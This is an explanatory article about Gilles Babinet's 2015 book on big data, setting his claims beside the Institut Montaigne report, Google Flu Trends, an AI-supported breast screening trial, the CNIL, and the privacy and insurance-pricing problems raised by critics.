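# Gilles Babinet's "Big Data, penser l'homme et le monde autrement" (2015)

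## The book, its author and what it means by big data

*Big Data, penser l'homme et le monde autrement* ("Big Data: thinking about man and the world differently") is a French book for general readers by the entrepreneur and digital adviser Gilles Babinet. Le Passeur, a Paris publisher, released it in early 2015. Babinet explains what big data is, what people can use it for, and which ethical questions machine learning and automation raise. "Big data" means data sets too large, fast or varied for conventional databases, and the methods for finding patterns in them.

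The book is usually dated to March 2015, although Les Rencontres Économiques' *Gilles Babinet*, a speaker's profile from a conference held that year, gives February. Some later citations give 2016, but Gilles Babinet's own website lists only the 2015 edition. The 2016 date may come from a reprint or from confusion with *Transformation digitale*, a different book that Babinet published with Le Passeur that year. It deals with the rise of digital platforms, but its long subtitle also contains the word "data".

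Babinet's first book for the same publisher, *L'Ère numérique* ("The Digital Age"), appeared in January 2014 and named five areas that digital technology was changing: education, health, the state, knowledge and production. The second book narrows the subject to data, which all five areas produce and use. Les Rencontres Économiques described its theme as the economic and social issues that come with the sudden arrival of data.

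### Babinet in 2015

Babinet was born in Paris in 1967, left school at 15 and passed the baccalauréat at 20 as an independent candidate. He founded his first company, which did building work at height, in 1989. By 2015 he had created nine companies, in fields including design and mobile music. The best known, Musiwave, sold ringtones and songs for mobile phones. The American firm Openwave bought it in 2006 for 139 million dollars.

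In 2011 Babinet became the first chair of the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), a new council that advised the French government on digital policy. He held the post until 2012. That year Fleur Pellerin, the minister for digital technologies, appointed him France's "Digital Champion" at the European Commission. In that role he promoted the benefits of a digital society and took part in debates on a common European policy. He also worked on reports for the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, including one on big data and connected objects that came out in April 2015, within weeks of the book.

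At the same time, he was executive chairman of Captain Dash, which sold data dashboards to other companies, and he had stepped back from running his other firms to concentrate on it. Its software showed a client's own business data, such as sales, alongside outside data on the weather, road traffic, school holidays, television audiences and Google searches, so that a marketing manager could look for links between them. Les Rencontres Économiques listed the company under "Big Data marketing", and the organisers of the World Nuclear Exhibition, a trade fair, later listed it under "decision-making tools".

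Babinet therefore had a commercial interest in the subject of his book, since readers he persuaded that companies must learn to use their data might become customers of Captain Dash. In *Discours, objets et imaginaires autour des technologies big data*, a master's thesis on French technology consultants, Ducrot (2017) argued that people who sell data services often use "big data" as a slogan and urge companies to act quickly or fall behind. Her evidence was limited to a handful of interviews and the consultants' own websites and brochures. She did not study Babinet, but he had the same incentive. This does not make his explanations wrong, and running such a company will have taught him what clients could and could not do with their data, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence wherever he promises a benefit.

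### Three Vs and a looser definition

Ducrot also credits Babinet with explaining big data by the "three Vs", and cites this book in her footnote. Volume is the quantity of data, velocity is the speed at which they arrive and need processing, and variety is the range of forms they take. A city's bus company, for example, might hold millions of ticket records, receive every vehicle's position several times a minute, and store camera images and written complaints as well.

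This three-part definition was already standard in France when the book appeared. *Big Data, l'accélérateur d'innovation* (2014), a white paper released a few months earlier by Institut G9+, a French association of digital professionals, called it the lowest common denominator among many competing definitions and traced it to a 2001 research note by the analyst Doug Laney. One contributor, Thibaut Munier, added that the concept of big data does not appear in Laney's note. Laney was writing about data management, and others turned his three dimensions into a definition of big data some ten years later.

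This definition is incomplete because it sets no threshold for any of the three Vs, and what is too large for a conventional database depends on the databases of the day. The statistician Tassi (2018) was slightly more precise in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the French statistical office's journal, describing volume by the quantity of data and the frequency of collection. At the limit, the data cover every case instead of a sample and are collected in real time.

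Some years after the book, Babinet put less weight on size. In an interview for *Data Talks*, a series from the data software company Splunk, he said that big data had no well-delimited academic definition. He thought people generally agreed that the term implied exponential growth in data, along with new methods and tools for analysing them. He described the idea of big data as making it possible to correlate structured data, which sit in ordered fields, as in a table of sales, with unstructured data, which don't. His example of unstructured data was conversations.

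The two definitions cover different things. A bank's ledger may grow by millions of lines a day, but every line has the same fields, so it has volume and velocity but almost no variety. A shop that compares its daily takings with the text of customer complaints is doing what Babinet described, though a year of both might fit on an ordinary laptop. Much of what Captain Dash offered was closer to the second case, because its appeal lay in combining different kinds of sources, whatever their size. Babinet's later wording suits that work better than the three Vs do, but it makes big data even harder to distinguish from ordinary analysis with a wider choice of sources. He added that someone still has to weed out the correlations that are not causal.

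### What had changed technically

Companies had kept customer files and mined them for marketing long before anyone spoke of big data, as an Institut G9+ white paper acknowledged. One difference was the growing supply of data. In the same paper, Henri Verdier, then France's chief data officer, described this change as the third act of a digital revolution. Computers became more powerful in the 1980s, and from the 1990s the internet connected first the computers and then their users. The third act began as people did more online and sensors multiplied, starting with those in mobile phones. Phones routinely record where they are and when their owners use them, information that nobody had previously paid to collect.

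Estimates of how fast digital data were growing varied a good deal. Luc Bretones, the vice-president of Institut G9+, wrote that they were more than doubling every 14 months. The journalist Kenneth Cukier and the Oxford scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, whose own book on big data came out in French in 2014, gave a doubling time of three years. Over three years, the first rate multiplies the stock of data by about six and the second by two. Because the estimates are so far apart, they are better taken as evidence of fast growth than as measurements of its rate.

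The other part was cost. In *Data Talks* Babinet said that what could require a million euros in 1995 was worth only ten euros some fifteen years later. The price therefore fell by a factor of 100,000, halving roughly every eleven months. He did not say which task he had in mind, so the figure gives only a sense of scale. The mechanism is clearer. In *La « vague de fond » du BigData*, an interview in a journal of the French statistical society, Arnaud Laroche (2014) explained that many small machines working in parallel had replaced large supercomputers. A firm could add or drop machines as needed, which brought the field within reach of small companies such as his own data consultancy, Bluestone.

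Many cheap machines are of no use without software to divide the work between them. Hadoop, the program Babinet singled out, does this. It spreads a large file over many ordinary computers, sends each of them the same short set of instructions, and then combines their answers. Counting words is the usual illustration. Suppose that three computers each hold one line of a text:

| Computer | Line it holds | Its own count |
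|---|---|---|
| A | data changes the city | data 1, changes 1, the 1, city 1 |
| B | the city counts the data | the 2, city 1, counts 1, data 1 |
| C | the data counts | the 1, data 1, counts 1 |

Each machine counts the words in its own line separately. The software then sorts the partial counts by word and assigns each machine some of the words to total. Computer A might take the words that begin with "c", computer B "data" and computer C "the". For "city" and "counts", A adds 1 and 1 to get 2 each, and it has a single 1 for "changes". B adds 1, 1 and 1 to get 3. C adds 1, 2 and 1 to get 4. The totals add up to twelve, the number of words in the three lines, and no computer has had to process the whole text.

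Splitting the count among machines is a waste of effort for twelve words but saves time for three billion. One machine reading a million words a second would need 50 minutes. Three would need about 17 minutes and three hundred would need ten seconds, plus the time to exchange the partial counts. Hadoop also keeps copies of each piece of a file on several machines, so that another can take over if one breaks down. This method suits counting because numbers can be added in any order with the same result. The middle value of a long list is harder to find this way, because no single portion of the list shows where the middle lies.

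The example also shows how software can bring unstructured data into an analysis. The three lines have no columns or fields, but the software turns them into a table of words, which an analyst can put beside a table of sales. Babinet credited Hadoop with making this kind of work possible.

### The history of data and the subtitle

Babinet covers the history of big data early in the book. He later gave a shorter version in *Data Talks*, limited to the recent past. In that version, the first tools appeared at the start of the 2000s, costs collapsed, and around the middle of the decade machine learning (methods by which a program derives its rules from examples) began to automate the analysis. His dates are approximate. Hadoop became a separate project in 2006, and machine learning is much older than he implied. Tassi names Vladimir Vapnik among its pioneers, and Vapnik's main books on the subject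 date from 1995 and 1998. The chronology describes when companies adopted these methods more accurately than when researchers invented them.

Tassi's history is much longer, going back some 5,000 years to officials in Mesopotamia who recorded information on clay tablets. Ancient states counted their inhabitants to raise taxes and find labour for temples and pyramids. For most of history, collecting data meant trying to count everything. Sampling replaced that approach only in the twentieth century, after the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer defended sampling at a congress in Berne in 1895. George Gallup made it famous in 1936 by predicting Franklin Roosevelt's re-election from a sample of voters. Automatic collection has since made it practical to record whole populations again, and Tassi treats big data as a return to the older approach with far better equipment.

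If people have counted one another for five millennia, counting alone doesn't justify the subtitle, which Zermatt Summit's short profile, *Gilles Babinet*, translates as "thinking the human being and the world differently". Babinet liked to make claims on this scale. In an interview with Revue Politique et Parlementaire in about 2016, he said that society was going through a "quasi rupture anthropologique", a near-break in what it is to be human, which affected every sector. He was complaining that French politicians had not noticed, and he did not explain what the break consisted of.

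In *Mise en données du monde*, a study for the Lyon metropolitan authority, Gargov, Baldassi and Rotrou (2017) borrowed the term "datafication" from Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger, who used it to mean quantifying parts of life that nobody had measured before. They reported that a quarter of the world's recorded information was digital in 2000 and more than 98% in 2013, but warned that these percentages miss the main point. Moving a paper archive onto a disk adds nothing to what people know, whereas a phone that logs its owner's movements creates a record where there was none, and that record may contradict what the owner believed about their own habits. They added that those who gather such data want to predict behaviour as well as understand it.

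Big data also changes the order of the work. A census office decides what it wants to know before it collects answers, whereas a telephone company collects records to run its network and someone thinks of the questions afterwards. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, whom Ducrot quotes, made a claim that is narrower than Babinet's and easier to defend. He saw this as a break with the classical model of experimental science, in which researchers design their observations to test a hypothesis.

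It also has a drawback, because data collected for other purposes may not suit the question. Tassi describes an attempt by Benjamin Sakarovitch and colleagues to estimate the resident population of France from mobile phone records. Antennas were dense in some areas and sparse in others, and the records covered only one operator's subscribers. The researchers concluded that the method could help study how social groups separate across a city, but that it was too early to use it for the exact counts official statistics require.

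## Decisions made from data in health, cities, business and government

Babinet was more interested in using data to make decisions, such as which patients to test or when to replace a machine part, than in using it to count people. The argument for this is that devices and websites record more of life than before, software can find patterns in these records that people would miss and use them to predict what will happen next, and acting on the predictions gives better results than relying on habit or expert judgement.

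Institut Montaigne's April report, *Big data et objets connectés* (2015), contains the fullest version of this argument to carry Babinet's name that year. He co-chaired its working group with Robert Vassoyan, the head of the French branch of Cisco, which sells network equipment. The report is a committee's work, so it shows what Babinet endorsed that spring, but the book may not take each step of the argument in the same way or use the same examples.

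Institut Montaigne was most explicit about the first two steps. It expected organisations to record even signals once considered too weak to keep. It also argued that errors matter less in very large data sets, and quoted the computer scientist Peter Norvig's view that simple models with a lot of data outperform elaborate models with less. Analysis lagged far behind collection, though. The research firm IDC estimated that only 22% of the digital data of 2013 were fit for analysis, and that less than 5% were ever analysed.

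The third step was a common claim at the time. Académie des technologies (2015), a French body of engineers and scientists, wrote that companies could now learn their customers' intentions from digital traces with unequalled precision. However, companies record clicks and purchases, and infer the intentions from them. The fourth step appears throughout the April report as promised benefits, including better-informed decisions and earlier, cheaper action.

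The most contestable claim in Institut Montaigne's report is that big data was expected to bring a retreat of the "quête de causalité", the search for causes, in favour of correlation. The claim follows Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger, who held that people would need to know only what happens, not why. This is right for some decisions. A shop that notices charcoal and mosquito spray selling in the same weeks can stock up on both without asking why. But cutting the price of charcoal to sell more spray would be a mistake, because warm evenings drive the sales of both. Correlation is enough for a forecast as long as conditions stay the same, but anyone who wants to change an outcome needs to know what causes it, and much of what the report promised involved changing outcomes.

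### The four fields

In health, Babinet took part in Epidemium, an open research programme that applied big data to cancer. According to Institut Curie (2017), a Paris cancer centre, the drug company Roche and La Paillasse, a community laboratory in Paris, created the programme in 2015. Chardronnet (2016), in *Epidemium ouvre les mégadonnées du cancer*, lists Babinet among the experts on its ethics and scientific committees, not among its founders. The first contest ran from 5 November 2015 to 6 May 2016, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un challenge web pour faire avancer l’épidémiologie du cancer*.

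Roche provided 200,000 euros and opened the data of 12 studies covering 8,000 patients. Sixteen teams entered the contest, about 300 people in all. The winning project, Baseline, gathered population-level figures on cancer cases and deaths from around the world and compared them with living conditions such as sunshine, smoking, diet and pollution to infer risk factors. The results did not change any patient's treatment. The team won 5,000 euros and six months to turn the project into a company.

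Comparing countries can suggest ideas about cancer but is a poor way to confirm them. Countries with many cars tend to record more cancer, partly because they are rich, their inhabitants live longer and their doctors look harder for tumours. National figures also don't show whether the people who breathed the dirty air were the ones who fell ill. The jury rewarded Baseline for the precision of its model, but Chardronnet doesn't mention anyone testing the risk factors on new data.

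The main city examples in the April report come from Cisco, whose French head was Babinet's co-chair. Cisco estimated that fifteen uses of connected devices could be worth 8.1 billion dollars to Chicago, of which 5.2 billion would go to the city administration. In one of them, sensors on lamp posts would detect passing cars and pedestrians, software would infer how much light the street needed, and the lamps would adjust automatically. Cisco expected this to save 200,000 dollars a month. For Copenhagen, which has about a fifth as many inhabitants, it expected a saving of 1.2 million dollars a month. The Copenhagen plan included new LED lamps, so part of that saving would have come from better bulbs rather than from the use of data.

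Another of the Copenhagen figures is inconsistent. Sensors in parking spaces were to guide drivers to free ones, which would save 3,600 litres of petrol a month and 234 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the petrol saved would account for about 8 tonnes a month, or 100 a year. These Copenhagen figures were all forecasts.

Institut Montaigne did describe one trial with real households, which began in May 2012. The electricity distributor ERDF and a social landlord offered 1,116 tenants in the Lyon area a website that compared their smart meter readings with the consumption of similar homes. The tenants still decided what to switch off. Only 216 of them logged in, and 40% of those said they had cut their consumption, which is about 86 households, or 8% of the panel. Those who logged in were probably keener to save electricity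 to begin with, and it is odd that a trial of meters relied on tenants' own reports. Institut Montaigne accepted that the result could hardly apply to the whole population.

The connected factory is the clearest case in business. Sensors record how a machine is running, software predicts that a part is about to fail, and a maintenance manager decides whether to stop production. The firm soon learns how good the predictions are, because the machine sits idle for an hour after a false alarm and breaks down when the software misses a failing part.

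Advertising, which Babinet discussed in his later interview with Splunk, is harder to judge. He quoted the retailer John Wanamaker's complaint that half of his advertising money was wasted and he did not know which half, and said that technology now greatly improved the return. A program measures what people click on and buy, predicts who is likely to buy next, and often chooses the advertisement itself. But likely buyers may buy without seeing an advertisement. Suppose a shoe shop advertises to 1,000 likely buyers and 100 of them buy a pair, while 95 of 1,000 similar people who saw no advertisement also buy one. The campaign then sold only about five extra pairs, even though the prediction was accurate.

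On government, Babinet's 2016 interview with Revue Politique et Parlementaire deals more with openness and participation than with prediction. He regretted that France had dropped from third to tenth place in the 2015 Open Data Index, which ranks states by how much data they publish for anyone to reuse. The main reason was that notaries' records, geographic data and company data were still available only for a fee. Babinet's model for making policy was the public consultation on minister Axelle Lemaire's digital law, in which nearly 20,000 citizens took part. Such a consultation can improve a draft, but it is weak evidence of what the country wants because it only collects the opinions of people who choose to give them. Parliament kept the final decision, and Babinet complained that its members had put back the only foolish parts.

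The April report has a better argument for data in government, based on medical records that the state failed to keep in usable form. Every French child has a paper booklet recording medical examinations and vaccinations. Nobody computerised the booklets, so researchers could not use them to follow up the hepatitis B campaign of 1994 to 1996, which reached 20 million people and later became controversial. Such a study would measure vaccinations and later illnesses to infer whether vaccinated people fell ill more often than others. Researchers would start with that question before turning to the data, and a complete record would help them answer it. The health ministry would then decide what to do.

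### How the consultants reached their billions

The consultancy A.T. Kearney, which produced the report's economic estimates, expected connected objects and big data to add 74 billion euros to the French economy in 2020 and 138 billion in 2025, or about 3.6% and 7% of output. The report's table of contents gives 88 and 162 billion instead. The differences are close to the expected sales of the devices themselves, 15 and 23 billion, which the consultants left out of the total to avoid counting them twice. The table of contents may show an earlier total that included those sales.

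The road accident estimate shows how the consultants worked. Speeding, alcohol, drugs and failure to give way together caused 63% of accidents. If 30% of cars were connected by 2020 and never had an accident of these kinds, the total would fall by 0.30 × 63%, or 19%. The consultants rounded this to 20% and, since accidents cost 22 billion euros a year, estimated a saving of 4.4 billion. The weak point is the assumption that connected cars would never have these accidents, which requires every sensor to work and every driver to leave it switched on.

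Other parts of the total depend on equally generous assumptions. Patients who do not take their medicines properly cost France up to 9 billion euros a year, and A.T. Kearney assumed that connected pill boxes and similar systems could eliminate 80% of this by 2025. It took that percentage from an article on pill boxes in a digital-health publication. It also assumed that four out of five factories would become 5% more productive, a gain of 16 billion euros on costs of 400 billion, and that government would save 3 to 7% of about 200 billion euros of public spending.

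Up to 20 billion euros of the 2025 figure came from housework. The consultants estimated that devices such as robot vacuum cleaners and smarter washing machines would free nearly five hours a week per person. They assumed that people would spend 2.5% of all the time they gained on paid work, at 54 euros an hour. Very little of this sum has to do with better decisions. Both target years have passed, but national accounts cannot show whether the forecast came true, because they do not separate the effects of connected objects from everything else that changes productivity.

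### From pattern to prediction

Going from finding a pattern to predicting with it is harder than the April report suggests, because comparing many series of figures produces many links by chance. For example, 1,000 unrelated series form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. By convention, a link counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. About 25,000 of the pairs (0.05 × 499,500 = 24,975) will therefore pass the test, although none of the links is real.

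Longer series do not lower that number. With 100 observations in each series, a correlation of about 0.2 is enough to pass, and with 10,000 about 0.02 is enough, but 5% of unrelated pairs pass either way. The false links do become very weak in longer series, so an analyst who ignores weak correlations will discard them. Testing on new data also helps. Of the 24,975 pairs, about 1,250 would pass a second independent test, 62 a third and 3 a fourth. Many firms cannot do this, since they have only one sales history. Repeated testing also removes only chance correlations, so two things that share a cause, like the charcoal and the mosquito spray, will pass every time.

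Google Flu Trends had both problems. Google launched it in 2008 on the idea that people with flu search for their symptoms before the official figures come out. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts visits to doctors for flu-like illness and publishes the figures a week or two later. Google's engineers compared 50 million common searches with 1,152 of the CDC's past data points and kept the 45 that matched best. With so many candidates and so few points to match, some searches fitted only because they were also popular in winter, and the engineers had to remove those about high-school basketball.

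Lazer and colleagues (2014) reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* that Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu, which came outside the usual season. Google revised the system, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. In February 2013 it predicted more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC recorded. Lazer and colleagues thought one likely cause was Google's changes to its search engine, which altered what people typed.

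They also compared the system with a simpler method, a projection from the CDC's own slightly out-of-date figures. The average error was 0.486 for Google Flu Trends, 0.311 for the projection and 0.232 for the two combined. The searches therefore contained useful information, but they were most useful as a supplement to conventional data. A year later, Institut Montaigne still listed Google Flu among its examples without mentioning the errors, although it added that the value of such tools for public health remained to be shown.

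### Data and understanding

Better statistics would have helped Google, but they would not answer the objection that Coutellec and Weil-Dubuc (2017) raise in *Big data ou l’illusion d’une synthèse par agrégation*. These two ethics researchers cite Babinet's book and question the promise in its subtitle. They dispute the belief that knowledge emerges when enough data of different kinds are put together. They begin with Henri Poincaré's remark that a heap of facts is no more a science than a heap of stones is a house.

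They argue that data are never simply given. Someone chose what to record, set up the instrument and filtered the results, usually with a hypothesis in mind, so the data are not free of theory. They also argue that interpretation lags behind collection. A laboratory can sequence the genomes of 1,000 people in a few days, but working out what the results mean takes far longer, and the gap keeps growing. Their third argument is that putting genes, scans and eating habits into one database requires turning them all into comparable numbers, which may erase the differences that made them worth combining.

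In its April report, Institut Montaigne suggested that long series of pedometer readings might help to detect Alzheimer's disease early. Coutellec and Weil-Dubuc also work on early diagnosis of the disease. In a database, a drop from 8,000 steps a day to 5,000 looks the same whether the wearer is becoming confused, has a sore knee, has just retired or keeps forgetting to put the device on. Asking the wearer might distinguish these cases, but collecting data from more pedometers would not.

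Coutellec and Weil-Dubuc go too far when they say that such aggregates cannot be interpreted from outside the database. Lazer and colleagues interpreted Google's estimates by comparing them with the official figures and asking why the two differed. A forecast that nobody understands can also be useful if someone checks it against what happens. The objection is much stronger against claims to have explained something, and the April report did not distinguish carefully between forecasts and explanations.

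Babinet later moved somewhat closer to his critics. In the Splunk interview he advised weeding out correlations that are not causal, giving the example that machine learning without human supervision might show that bicycle sales in Japan influence flu epidemics in Europe. This advice is hard to reconcile with the move away from causality in the report by the working group he had co-chaired.

The bicycle example makes the supervisor's job look easy because anyone can see that the conclusion is absurd. Bicycle sales and flu both follow the seasons, so the correlation may not be a fluke. It could recur every year and might be of some use as a forecast. It would mislead only someone who treated it as causal, for example by restricting bicycle sales to prevent flu. Harmful correlations are usually plausible, like the one between the advertisement and the shoes, so common sense is not enough to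 catch them. In the same interview, Babinet called big data a powerful way to detect causal links among many factors, citing models of Covid-19's spread that drew on climate, distancing and vaccination. But governments tightened distancing when cases rose and relaxed it as more people were vaccinated, so the separate effects are very hard to disentangle by analysis alone.

### A trial in breast screening

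The most reliable way around this difficulty is to choose at random who gets the new method. A Swedish trial did this with about 106,000 women who came for breast screening. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each X-ray, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, an AI program first gave each image a risk score based on its features. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read the riskiest, where they could also see the areas the program had marked as suspicious. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

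Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in The Lancet in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*. Radiologists working with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI cut image-reading work by 44%. Because the women were assigned to the two groups at random, the difference is very probably due to the new procedure rather than to differences between the women. These results support the fourth step of the argument much better than anything in the April report, because the new procedure was compared with trained specialists following an established routine.

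The success came under favourable conditions, however. The question was fixed in advance, so nobody was searching thousands of variables for unsuspected links, and developers can train such a program on old images for which doctors already know whether the woman had cancer. The benefit might also differ in countries where only one radiologist normally reads each image. Finding more tumours does not necessarily save more lives, because some would never have caused harm. A better early sign is the number of cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings, many of which are fast-growing or were missed the first time. These were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The result also does not show that the pedometers and pill boxes of 2015 improve health, and each would need its own trial.

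## Privacy, the power of algorithms and regulation

Even if a trial proved that pedometers improve health, they would leave a record of how their wearers live. Such records pose at least three dangers, which people often group together as privacy. An employer who reads the step counts learns facts about the wearer. A company that compares the counts with other people's may predict a heart attack. A company that has millions of wearers' records, and the computers and staff to analyse them, gains power over customers and rivals who have neither.

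Intrusion on privacy, decisions based on prediction, and market dominance can each occur without the others. A colleague who glances at someone's pedometer may learn something private without predicting anything. A lender can refuse a customer because her neighbours repay late, without learning anything private about her. A map service can dominate its market with traffic data that no longer identify any driver. A rule that solves one of these problems may therefore do nothing about the other two.

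Published descriptions of Babinet's book mention the ethics of machine learning and automation, but not his conclusions about the dangers of each. He wrote the preface to ISTE's *Les Big Data et l'éthique*, a book on medical data with sections on consent, anonymisation and profiling, but that does not commit him to its arguments. Better evidence of his position comes from the Institut Montaigne report of April 2015 and from his remarks about the CNIL, the French data protection authority created in 1978.

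### From closing the CNIL to consulting it

In February 2013, Babinet told the magazine L'Usine nouvelle that a courageous government could create one or two million skilled jobs in five years if it stopped worrying about whom it offended. As an example, he wanted the government to thoroughly reform or close the CNIL, which he called "une ennemie de la Nation" (an enemy of the nation) for regulating excessively.

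In *Question écrite n° 24191*, Chassaigne (2013), a left-wing deputy, quoted the interview and asked Fleur Pellerin, the minister who had appointed Babinet, for her view of it. He described the remark as a call to close the CNIL, although the quotation also mentioned reform as an alternative. His question lapsed without an answer in 2017. The quoted passage does not link particular rules to particular jobs, so Babinet's figure cannot be checked from it.

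The CNIL itself conceded a milder version of the complaint. In the early 2010s, one of its representatives told deputies at the Assemblée nationale that the law had created it to supervise large public files, and that it was poorly equipped to steer anything as complex as the data economy. Complaints and requests for advice were growing by about 20% a year. The CNIL's *Rapport présenté en séance plénière* likewise described the world in which it was founded as simple and fairly static. These points support reform, but an overloaded regulator may need more staff and wider powers, which is not what Babinet was asking for.

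Two years later, Babinet put his name to a much more conciliatory text. The working group he co-chaired included a CNIL employee, and Institut Montaigne proposed developing the CNIL's role as an adviser. The main tool would be the "rescrit", an advance ruling that binds the body that issues it. For example, a start-up that wanted to combine shopping records with location data could ask the CNIL whether this was lawful and rely on the answer even if the CNIL later changed its position.

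The idea of the rescrit came from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Institut Montaigne added that such rulings must not hamper later inspections. This condition is necessary because a program that learns from new data may soon differ from the one the CNIL approved. Babinet could present the rescrit as the reform he had asked for in 2013, though the proposal does not show whether he had changed his mind about the rest.

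### Consent, fairness and control

To limit what others learn about a person, Institut Montaigne recommended "privacy by design", in which developers build data protection into a product and collect only the data the service needs. This is hard to reconcile with the report's strong support for keeping even the weakest signals in case they prove useful later. A pedometer that discards each day's route, for example, protects its wearer but deprives future researchers of the data.

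Anonymisation permanently breaks every link between a record and a person. A company may then use the record freely, but the record often loses much of its commercial value. As a compromise, some companies wanted to replace each name with a code and keep the list of matches separately, though anyone who obtains the list can reverse the process. The CNIL and its European counterparts mostly opposed giving such data a special legal status, because dishonest firms might use that status to get around the rules.

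Babinet was more worried about prediction than his economic chapters suggest. He warned that algorithms would estimate the chance that someone will have a heart attack, default on a mortgage or commit a crime, and that society might start to punish people for their intentions. He also warned that a badly designed algorithm could discriminate systematically without anyone intending or noticing it.

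Asking for consent does not solve this, because nobody can foresee every later use of the data. Institut Montaigne thought consent was either too restrictive to let companies extract the value of big data or too weak to protect anyone. It preferred "loyauté", or fair dealing, under which a company could reuse data for purposes compatible with what the customer originally intended but would need consent for anything else. For example, selling someone's step counts to their insurer without asking would be unfair.

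This is a sensible rule for the clear cases, but the report allowed the consent to be "explicit or implicit". Implicit consent might mean continuing to use an app after its terms have changed. The report itself said that terms of use had grown so long that customers could hardly understand them.

The third danger, concentration, motivated two of the proposals. One concerned application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. Institut Montaigne wanted European legal conditions that would override private contracts, so that nobody could use data without the supplier's knowledge. An API can also help enforce such conditions, because if outside companies send queries instead of downloading a whole database, its owner can cut them off when they misuse the answers.

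However, closing the API does not recover answers that a company has already copied. In the report's example, when someone deletes a message on Twitter, other services that reused it are supposed to stop using it too, but it is hard to check whether they have.

The other proposal was a right to data portability, which would let people move their data from one service to another without the first being able to object. A runner could take five years of training records to a rival app. This would make it easier to leave, but the old app would still have whatever it had learned from millions of other runners. In *Des données et des hommes*, written for the Council of Europe, the Belgian researcher Antoinette Rouvroy (2016) explains that the usefulness of each piece of data depends on how many others an analyst can connect it with. A new app that received a thousand runners' records this way would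 therefore still be far behind.

The report said less about the concentration of data by the state. It proposed that government departments eventually pool their data in a unified database, saying only that they should first settle questions of governance and protection. It reported that Cisco expected benefits for Chicago including facial recognition cameras that would prevent 420 crimes a year, but did not discuss in that passage what the cameras would record about everyone else.

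### A separate price for each person

Insurance is a good test of these proposals because an insurer can do harm while respecting everyone's privacy. Suppose an insurer covers 100 people, of whom 90 will cost it 500 euros each this year and ten will cost it 5,500 each. The total is 90 × 500 + 10 × 5,500 = 100,000 euros. If the insurer cannot tell who will cost more, it charges everyone 1,000 euros, before expenses and profit.

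Suppose a health insurer charges 100 customers 1,000 euros each. With an accurate prediction for each customer, it can charge 90 of them 500 euros and the other ten 5,500. Its income stays the same, because the 90 save 45,000 euros in total and the ten pay 45,000 more, and nobody is any healthier. People buy insurance because they might turn out to be among the ten, and this pricing takes that protection away from those who need it most.

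In the Splunk interview some years after the book, Babinet said that insurers had long adjusted car premiums for factors such as age and address, and that big data now allowed them to set individual prices. He said American insurers could require a device in the car to adjust premiums and payments, and that one could imagine what the same approach would mean for health. He worried that data could make the relationship between insurers and the people they insure even more unequal.

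In the example, though, a large majority of the insured benefit from individual prices. The conflict is therefore as much between the ten and the other 90 as between customers and the company, and the size of that majority makes it harder to resolve politically.

A serious argument for such prices is that drivers who know a device is measuring their speed may slow down. If five of the ten expensive customers became careful enough to cost only 500 euros each, the total would fall from 100,000 to 75,000 euros, and even a shared premium would drop to 750 euros. The argument is much weaker for illness, because someone born with a heart defect cannot respond this way.

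It also requires the insurer to measure the behaviour that causes the cost. Cousin (2016), in *Dominique Cardon, À quoi rêvent les algorithmes*, repeats Cardon's story that insurers found customers who buy felt pads for their table legs to be unusually careful. A discount for buying the pads would mostly increase purchases of pads rather than make customers more careful.

Consent would not protect the ten. Suppose the insurer leaves everyone free to keep their data private, but offers a premium of 500 euros to anyone whose data show a low risk. Those who have something to gain will accept, and the others must share the remaining costs:

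| Low-cost customers who share their data | Their premium | Customers who do not share | Premium for those who do not share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | €1,000 |
| 45 | €500 | 55 | €1,409 |
| 80 | €500 | 20 | €3,000 |
| 90 | €500 | 10 | €5,500 |

Each person who agrees to share their data makes refusal more expensive for the rest. In the end, the ten who disclosed nothing pay the full cost of their illnesses, because they can be identified as ill by their refusal. Everyone whose data was transferred had consented.

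Most privacy rules would also fail. Fair-dealing rules would stop a pedometer company from secretly selling records to the insurer, but customers could still send their own for a discount, and a right to portability would make this easier. Anonymisation would not help either, because an insurer could find the felt-pad pattern in anonymous shopping records and then ask each applicant what they had bought.

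An effective rule would have to govern the price. The state could forbid insurers to use certain predictions, or require them to charge everyone the same premium. The rule would have to bind every insurer, because a competitor free to charge 600 euros would quickly attract the 90 lower-risk customers. If insurance were voluntary, some of these customers might also drop it rather than pay 1,000 euros to cover 500 euros' worth of risk, so the rule might need compulsory membership or a subsidy.

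### Rouvroy, Cardon and Morozov

Three other writers in the French debate of 2015 and 2016 raised objections that go beyond privacy. They were writing about big data in general, and nothing suggests that they were responding to Babinet.

Rouvroy argues that big data analysis breaks behaviour into fragments and looks for patterns across many people, so it can classify someone without considering them as a whole person. Institutions then use the resulting categories to decide who deserves help or an opportunity, a question that citizens used to settle through politics or agreement. People also lose the chance to dispute how they are described if they never see the category they have been placed in. With Thomas Berns, Rouvroy called this form of power "algorithmic governmentality".

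An employment office might offer a woman less training because people with similar online habits took a long time to find work. This could happen even if she had told the office nothing she wanted to keep private. Anonymity might not help her either, because a system can apply the profile to whoever is using a particular phone without knowing that person's name.

Babinet could best answer that offices classified people long before computers, often on a clerk's unrecorded hunch. An auditor can at least count a program's decisions and check whether they disadvantage some group. Rouvroy was also examining a draft revision of the Council of Europe's data protection convention that would let people learn the reasoning behind a result applied to them. That would be useful to someone refused by a bank over a debt she had already repaid, but less useful to someone who learned that she had paid more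 because she had not bought felt pads, since the reason would be accurate and she would have nothing to correct.

Rouvroy also contrasts two ways of thinking about personal data. One treats data as goods that people should be able to sell. The other, which she says prevails in Europe, holds that the law should limit the power that data give to those who control them. Institut Montaigne drew on both. It wanted people to manage their "data capital" and the law to reduce the imbalance in exchanges of data. The insurance example supports legal limits, because the 90 could make a good bargain with their data and leave the ten worse off.

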